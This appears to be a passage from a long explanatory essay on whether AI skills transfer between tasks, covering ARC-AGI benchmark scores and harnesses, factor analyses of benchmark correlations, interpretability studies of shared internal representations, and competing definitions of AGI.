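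In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. Suppose that in the first example pair, red starts four cells above blue and ends up resting on top of it. "Move red down four cells" would fit that pair. In the second pair, red starts three cells to the left of blue and ends up against its left edge, so neither the direction nor the distance is fixed. Blue stays in place both times, and "red moves straight towards blue and stops on contact" fits both pairs. The solver must then get every cell of the test answer right. If the test grid puts red below blue, the solver will need this general rule, because neither pair shows red moving up.

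The original collection had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which Chollet kept private. Most of the 1,000 were made by hand, because if a program had generated them, a solver could have worked out that program. Chollet admitted that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, that nobody had shown that a high score predicted success at anything else, and that marking each puzzle right or wrong was crude. He thought it might be better to let the solver ask for more examples and to score it by how much feedback it needed.

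### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. A solver might have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 300 seconds to solve one of these puzzles, compared with 30 for the originals.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The player gets no instructions and must discover even what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, lists exploration, planning, memory and the choice of goals among the new abilities the games require. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the interactive test Chollet wanted in 2019.

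The foundation made 135 games and published 25 as a demonstration. It kept the other 110 private and deliberately made them harder than the public ones and different in kind. To check that two games were distinct, its designers asked whether a single program that solved both could be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This test is a practical version of Chollet's idea of measuring novelty by program length.

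The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1% for the level. A cap limits the reward for beating the baseline, and later levels carry more weight. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

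The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### How quickly the scores rose

Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in a puzzle before the network answers. Scores then rose with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. The ARC Prize Foundation says that language models without such reasoning still did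 poorly in March 2026.

On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's verified scores rose from 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 92.5% for its GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports two intermediate scores. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and the company Poetiq reached 54% at about $30 by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its solutions.

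Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. When the benchmark was released, the best model was Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% under the scoring rule as the foundation revised it in April. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37% under the original rule, which compared models with the second-best of ten people. Alberto's newsletter piece *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With different software around it, Astra scored 99.9%.

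### Practice on similar puzzles

A rise this steep could mean that models have become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks, or that developers have trained them on similar ones. The foundation believes the second explanation accounts for part of the progress on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the practice puzzles cover the possibilities so densely that a private test puzzle is likely to resemble one of them.

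The foundation's evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test files represent colours by numbers, and the prompt did not include the name ARC-AGI or a key to the colours. The model's reasoning still used "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct codes, so its training data clearly included ARC data. Public ARC files and discussions of them are common on the web, so this does not show that its developer generated new puzzles, or how much of its score came from practice.

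Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a much smaller network, with only 75 million weights, that its researchers trained from scratch on ARC data alone. The company reports that it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 after little more than four hours of training and testing on one graphics processor. The network cannot hold a conversation or write a program, but its skill did carry over to puzzles with new rules. This is near transfer, and it weakened quickly on ARC-AGI-2, where the same approach solved only about 17% of the puzzles. The designers had also built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the network, which is a prior in Chollet's sense.

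ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to prepare for, because the public games reveal less about the private ones. But developers have known the format since its release, and they can make their own games. The foundation tries to keep systems built specially for the benchmark off its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect what a company trained a model on.

Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, offers a partial check. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and that its score of 43.4 was statistically tied with those of two other models. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this is consistent with training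 on data from the same genre of game, though his benchmark cannot identify what data Anthropic used. The pattern resembles the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues found. However, a single game on which the newer model did worse is weak evidence, and ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning.

The foundation also suspects practice for a more general reason. It argues that reasoning models do well only in fields that their base model knows thoroughly and where a program can check the answers. The GURU experiments fit the first condition, since transfer was greatest in the subjects the base model had probably seen most. The foundation says that human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by knowledge of the field. That claim is too strong, since people rarely recognised the Tower of Hanoi in the story about monsters.

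### Help from the surrounding software

A model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is a program that shows the model the grid, sends its moves to the game and controls how much of the game's history the model can see. It may also include advice or tools.

The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 rose from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. TR87 is not on the foundation's list of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the strategies in the harness seem to have transferred to one new game and not to another. This result is more mixed than the foundation's conclusion that gains from a specially designed harness do not carry over to unseen games.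 The researchers who wrote the strategies also deserve part of the credit for the 97.1% score.

In July, OpenAI objected to how the official harness handled memory. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of what came before. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

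The 38.3% is not comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, though some coverage treated it as a victory, because Opus 5 earned its score on private games, which are harder. OpenAI's before-and-after comparison doesn't have this problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted settings of this kind as fair, provided they are general features that every customer can use. He ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

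ARC Prize now reports scores with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes, and every company's models use the same interface. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own memory management features. The table shows Astra's scores and the approximate cost of each run on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
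|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the Standard harness, it did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible replies, which the harness can preserve.

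The adapter contains no information about the games, so it can't have supplied their rules. It let Astra remember what it had worked out, as the human testers could. The 99.9% score is therefore better evidence than the Duke result that a model can learn these games as it plays. The Standard score depends partly on a separate skill, knowing what to write down for later. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should have this skill too, and it treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies.

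OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% as saturating the benchmark. That is accurate for the adapter, but the Standard score of 62.7% leaves plenty of room for improvement. According to TNW, many reports also compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on that harness is still very large for two months.

### Efficient in moves

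With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people even in games they could solve. Astra kept track of each game in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. These notes are direct evidence that Astra learned during play, because they contain rules and positions specific to the game. They don't show how it learned to take such notes, which it could have done by practising on thousands of similar games.

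Astra was far less cost-efficient than the human testers. If the 99.9% run covered each of the 55 games once, it cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. Most of that paid for their time. The energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent per game at household electricity prices.

A larger omission from the game score is everything Astra learned before its first move, the relevant part of which Chollet's formula would count as priors. The omission would matter less if Astra and the testers had started with similar knowledge. The games were meant to ensure that by relying only on innate ideas about objects, numbers and space, but a developer who trains a model on similar games gives it much more than that. The testers presumably had an advantage too, from years of playing other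 computer games. Without knowing what Astra trained on, nobody can tell how much of its success is efficient learning in Chollet's sense and how much is near transfer from practice.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and its games cover a small part of those skills. The games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike most problems outside a game.

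The validity problem that Chollet raised in 2019 also remains. The foundation says the first two versions signalled the arrival of reasoning models, which soon proved useful for programming. But those models improved at many other things over the same period, so we can't tell from the timing whether the skill needed for the puzzles made them useful.

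## Correlated benchmark scores and shared internal parts

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Reasoning models, for example, improved at the ARC puzzles, programming and much else over the same period. Some researchers take this correlation as a sign of a single general ability. Others have looked inside trained networks and found the same parts used in several tasks. Wide transfer between skills would produce both patterns, but other causes could too. Neither pattern establishes transfer, because neither comes from training a model on one task and measuring the effect on another.

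### Factor analysis and human test scores

People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to have a good memory and be good at spatial puzzles. Psychologists measure this tendency with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means two sets of scores have no linear relationship. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

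Factor analysis tries to explain many correlations with a few hidden quantities, called factors. A researcher gives the same tests to many people, calculates the correlation between every pair of tests, and looks for the factors that best reproduce those correlations. With a single factor, the model is:

standardised test score = loading × factor + remainder

The loading measures how closely a test follows the factor, and the remainder is specific to that test. If two tests share only the factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a spatial test with a loading of 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor explains. That share is 64% for the vocabulary test and 36% for the spatial test, or 50% on average. In people, a general factor usually explains 40% to 50%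 of the variation across a set of tests.

People have this general factor, although the studies of Latin, chess and music lessons found weak far transfer between skills. Skills can therefore share a strong general factor even when practicing one barely improves the others.

### General factors in language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors: comprehension (33% of the variation), plain text prediction (31%) and reasoning (17%). The factors were correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51. The statistical fit was poor, as expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples grouped most of the tasks similarly.

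Burnell and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at text prediction (−0.50). This is hard to reconcile with a single ability that governs everything, though the study compared different developers' models and doesn't prove that the fine-tuning caused either difference.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, with 591 models and 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average of 0.73, and one general factor explained 65.6% of the variation, more than is usual in people. They suggest the difference is partly due to measurement. Some benchmarks have thousands of questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, so luck has little effect on the score. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, closer to the human figure but still above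 it.

The choice of tests probably matters too. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Practice with MMLU's multiple-choice format could raise all nine scores, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that skill with the format carries over between subjects. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, but that model failed, and they chose their final model after trying several others. They call the general factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only learned expertise.

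Naming the factors is partly a matter of judgement. Burnell and colleagues count HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, as a test of domain knowledge, while Ilić and Gignac count it as a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that Ilić and Gignac matched tests to abilities by reading descriptions of the tests. The *ADELE technical blog* uses the conflict between the three-factor and one-factor results as an example of the danger of drawing conclusions from tests that cover too few abilities.

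### Newer analyses

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. A model's position on the scale gives its expected score on every benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that these predictions match the real scores well. It also used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive. Many models lacked scores on some tests, so the analysis estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

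*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a much higher share, 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. This figure is less impressive than it sounds. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, the first component's share is:

share of variation = (1 + (number of tests − 1) × correlation) ÷ number of tests

With five tests, the share would be 20% even if the tests were unrelated, and 90% if their average correlation were about 0.88. The share depends on how many tests the researchers include and how similar those tests are, so a rise from 50% to 90% between two studies is not evidence that models have become more general.

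Epoch AI later compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small gap seems to support the idea of a common ability, but Epoch AI warns that differences in release date inflate some of the correlations. One measure covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in nearly the same order on almost any test, because newer models are generally more capable.

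Model size has a similar effect. Size had a correlation of 0.54 with Ilić and Gignac's general factor, and Burnell and colleagues found correlations of 0.49 to 0.70 between the logarithm of size and their three factors. Larger and newer models usually also have more training data in every subject, so their scores in different subjects can rise together whether or not learning one subject helps with another.

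### Two worlds with identical scores

Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on every task, with a "contingent" world, where developers must work on each ability separately but customers want them all. Benchmark scores look about the same in both. A small invented example shows why, using a milder version of the deep world in which skills only help one another.

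Three developers train models in mathematics, programming and translation. They spend 2, 4 and 6 units of training on each skill. In the separate world, a unit adds 10 points to the skill it trains and nothing to the others. In the helping world, it adds 4 points to that skill and 3 to each of the other two:

mathematics score in the separate world = 10 × mathematics training

mathematics score in the helping world = 4 × mathematics training + 3 × programming training + 3 × translation training

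The formulas for programming and translation follow the same pattern. In both worlds, the three models score 20, 40 and 60 on every test. The correlation between any two skills is 1, and a general factor explains all the variation, even in the world where no skill helps another. The developers could not tell which world they live in by collecting more models or benchmarks of this kind.

Now suppose that the developer with the lowest scores adds 3 units of training in mathematics alone.

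| | Mathematics | Programming | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in either world | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After, in the separate world | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| After, in the helping world | 32 | 29 | 29 |

The programming and translation scores now distinguish the two worlds. Cheng, Hao and colleagues' GURU experiment was a test of this kind. Only some domains gained from training in others, so real models seem to have features of both worlds, although part of the improvement may have come from eliciting skills the models already had.

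Uneven training can leave weaker evidence in the scores themselves. If a developer in the example moves one unit from mathematics to programming, a 20-point gap opens between the two skills in the separate world, but only a 2-point gap in the helping world. Epoch AI found a pattern of uneven strengths in its second component, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Models that score high on this component tend to be strong at operating software over many steps and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI reads this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

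This evidence is weak because the second component was only borderline significant and outsiders don't know how developers divide their training. The component would be small if skills transferred strongly, but also if developers tended to train on the same things. Epoch AI suggests checking whether an uncontaminated test of some unusual skill also follows the general pattern. But without access to the training data, nobody can be sure which skills are unusual for a model.

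### Tracing and changing a network's parts

Researchers can look inside a network to see whether two tasks use the same internal parts. At each layer, the network represents a token as a long list of numbers. Patterns in that list, called features, tend to stand for particular things, such as a country or the past tense. If the same feature is active in two tasks, the tasks have similar representations. To show that both tasks use the feature, researchers have to change it and see whether both outputs change. They can remove it, which is a form of component ablation, or replace it with another.

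As with component ablation, even a successful intervention doesn't show whether the network learned the feature from one task and reused it for the other. Finding that out requires changing the training.

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method for following features through a network. The researchers trained a more readable component to imitate the network's MLP layers, then replaced those layers with it. They used this replacement model to graph which features contributed to which others on the way to an answer. Because the graphs describe an imitation, the researchers also needed to check important steps by intervening in the original model.

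*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas internally before answering "Austin", and the researchers could manipulate that step. They also found that the model used both language-specific circuits and circuits shared between languages. The shared circuits were more prominent than in a smaller, less capable model. This fits the idea that reuse grows with capability, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

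Lindsey and colleagues found reuse in arithmetic as well, with the same addition circuitry active in different contexts. One would expect this if a model had learned to add instead of memorising a separate procedure for each kind of text. But they highlighted particular cases, so the finding doesn't show how often the model reuses the circuitry or whether practice in one context improved performance in the others.

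Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing in the later layers. The models still performed better in the dominant training language, so sharing most features doesn't guarantee equal skill. This may help explain why Longpre and colleagues found little symmetry in transfer between languages.

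### A shared workspace

The most direct evidence that one representation can serve many tasks comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers, at Anthropic, developed a method called the Jacobian lens to find internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later. They calculated how a tiny change in one layer would affect the last layer and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

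change in the last layer ≈ J × change in this layer

J is a large table of numbers, with one version for each layer. Averaging keeps a pattern's general effects and removes those specific to one text. Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns they found the J-space, and compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a shared channel makes it available to many specialised parts of the brain. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

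Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 several prompts about France and replaced its internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The same replacement changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had kept a separate representation of the country for each kind of question, a single change should have altered at most one answer.

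The France example is a favourable one. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may not have found the right patterns for them.

Similar swaps provide causal evidence that different languages share internal representations. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it represented the English word "big" in its middle layers before answering in Chinese. When the researchers replaced the representations of "big" and "bigger" with those of "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

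Only some uses of a piece of knowledge went through the J-space. When the researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it said the passages were in French. Asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passages in fluent Spanish. A single model can evidently use a shared representation for flexible tasks and more specialised processing for a task it was trained to do on vast amounts of text.

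Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active patterns at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell well below that of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Sentiment classification and MMLU were essentially unaffected.

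The MMLU result affects how to interpret benchmark correlations, because nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from that exam. They studied much older models, but the MMLU result suggests that a set of tests can yield a strong general factor without measuring the representations that support flexible reasoning.

### Doubts and a test that changes the training

The lens can only find concepts that match a single token, and it may pick up part of a neighbouring concept. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, discusses this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). For example, the pattern for "France" might contain a general "Frenchness" that also points towards "Paris". Replacing the pattern could then change the final answer directly, without altering an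 intermediate step that the model uses.

Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used the concept before computing the answer. Nanda finds this persuasive overall and replicated the main results on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. But in some of the Qwen prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. He accepts that models have some form of shared working memory but is not convinced that it has all the properties the paper attributes to it.

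In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations when no one interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space, and removing the implanted patterns largely reversed the improvement.

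This comes closer to demonstrating transfer than the France experiment does. Training on one task changed performance on another, and the ablation identified representations that mediated the change. This is near transfer, because the situations stayed the same, and it concerns conduct more than skill. The same design could test whether training in mathematics improves scheduling through a shared representation.

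### Do separate networks converge?

Researchers have also compared separately trained networks. Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, whatever their design or modality. As López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, the reasoning is that images and text are partial views of the same world, so a network that learns either one well should discover some of the same structure. Training on more tasks should strengthen the effect, because fewer representations can satisfy all of them.

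Huh and colleagues measure convergence by checking whether two networks place the same items close together. Suppose a vision network represents photographs of beagles and spaniels similarly, and keeps both far from photographs of lorries. A language network agrees with it if it arranges the captions of those photographs in the same way. Two networks can arrange items identically while using completely different numbers to represent them, so a part taken from one might not work in the other. Agreement between separately trained networks also can't be the result of transfer between them, though it may indicate that transfer would be possible.

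López-Cardona and colleagues looked for further support in 25 brain-imaging studies, reasoning that brains and good models should converge if both represent the same world. Most of the studies trained a simple mathematical mapping to predict brain activity from a model's internal activity. Larger models generally predicted brain activity better. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the hypothesis overall.

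Lin and colleagues, in one of the reviewed studies, challenged the link between similarity and model size. Larger models represent each word with more numbers, which can improve the mapping's fit even if the model has learned nothing useful. When they corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. This shows that a rise in similarity with model size can be partly an artefact of the measurement. It doesn't rule out convergence, because other work in the review still found similarities that specific properties of language help explain.

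Similarity between representations can also have no effect on behaviour. Qiu and colleagues matched BAGEL's representation of a new object's name almost perfectly to that of its pictures, but the model still didn't draw the object if they made the change too late in the network. In Kareer and colleagues' robot experiments, greater overlap was associated with greater transfer, though better training could have caused both.

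Gupta and colleagues put BERT's layers into an image classifier. Moving parts between networks in this way is a stronger test of the hypothesis than comparing the networks' activity. Repeating the experiment with many language networks that vary widely in their similarity to vision networks would show whether that similarity predicts how much the receiving network gains.

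## Definitions of artificial general intelligence and what each asks of transfer

Whether a system needs transfer to count as AGI depends on the definition. Chollet's is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes definitions that require a system to perform tasks straight away from those that only require it to be able to learn them. Definitions also differ in whether they cover all tasks, all tasks people can do, or only those people consider important.

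To see these differences, suppose a company fills a drive with specialist networks, one for every task anyone has listed, from reading X-rays to drafting wills. A rule sends each request to the right network. The networks all match human experts, but the company trained each one from scratch, so the system covers every known task without any transfer between them. Its weights are fixed, so if a new task appears, the rule can only pick the specialist that looks closest, and the system will probably do badly until the company collects examples and trains another network.

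### Goals in every environment

The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a board game or a series of coin tosses to guess. Their formula covers every environment whose rules a computer could simulate:

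universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

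The total reward from any environment cannot exceed 1. In one example, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches between "up" and "down", and the available reward halves every round. Each round without a switch, the agent loses half of what it could still earn, so it earns more if it works out the rule quickly.

The agent has to learn within each environment because nobody tells it the rules. It does not have to transfer what it learns between environments, since the formula scores each one separately and does not measure whether practice in one improves results in another. The agent gets full credit for results that its prior knowledge helped it achieve, whereas Chollet's formula would lower its score for having that knowledge.

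Legg and Hutter discuss IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which is in effect a drive with one specialist. Deep Blue would score very low on their measure, because it can only play chess, and chess is complex enough to have a tiny weight. A simple program that records which actions have been rewarded would score higher. The full drive has many more specialists, but each would add little because most human work is also complex. The drive would also fail in countless simple environments that nobody had thought to list. A new task would not lower its score, because the sum already includes every computable environment, whether or not anyone has encountered it.

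Nobody can calculate this score exactly, since no program can find K in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weighting is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

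### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, who review nine definitions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), approve of this one's focus on what a system can do, however it works. But they note that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and that legal or social obstacles may keep a capable system from producing economic value.

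This definition does not require transfer, though transfer may be the cheapest way for a developer to meet it. A collection of specialist systems would qualify if together they could do most paid work without supervision. That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because many jobs involve noticing and handling unusual events. "Highly autonomous" may therefore require some ability to handle novelty, even though the definition never mentions it.

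The drive could also lose its status as the economy changed. Suppose it could do 90% of all work by value at first, and each year unfamiliar work replaced 5% of what it could still do. It would fall below half in the twelfth year unless the company added new specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues raise the related problem that evaluators would have to test the system on an ever-growing set of tasks.

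### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose grading performance and generality separately. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. At the higher levels, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, a "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Google DeepMind has since renamed the Virtuoso level "Exceptional".

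A narrow system has to reach a given level only on a clearly defined task or set of tasks, whereas a general system must reach it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the scale that lists Deep Blue as a Virtuoso narrow system. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as only Emerging AGI because they were competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most.

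Morris and colleagues give learning a larger role than OpenAI's definition does, calling the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. They do not explicitly require old skills to help with new ones, so a system that learned each task from scratch might pass. But if learning counts as a task like any other, a Competent AGI would have to learn about as well as the median skilled adult. The definition would then require transfer in practice, because a system could hardly learn that well without reusing much of what it already knew.

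The drive would probably fail, because it would be a huge collection of narrow systems, unable to learn the first new task it was given. It could pass under a literal reading of the wording, since a system's level depends on its performance on most tasks and learning is only one of them. But under that reading, it would make little sense to call learning a prerequisite.

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. An earlier definition had already turned a similar list into a score.

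### Ten cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities. Psychologists built the theory over decades using factor analysis, the method that also revealed the general factor in test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

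| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, notes that breadth here means coverage of the ten areas and does not include transfer to new conditions. Two of the areas do test learning. On-the-spot reasoning includes a test of adaptation, in which the system must infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its answers. Long-term memory storage covers retaining new information, such as a procedure or a user's preferences. Transfer could help with both, but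 neither measures whether one skill makes another easier to learn.

The drive could get close to a full score. Because its weights are fixed and it has nowhere to save new information, it would get nothing for long-term memory storage and might lose points for on-the-spot reasoning. Specialists could earn nearly all of the other 80 points. The drive would fall short of AGI but score far above GPT-5, and its high total would hide the weakness that matters most on new tasks. Its performance on tasks outside the ten areas would not affect its score.

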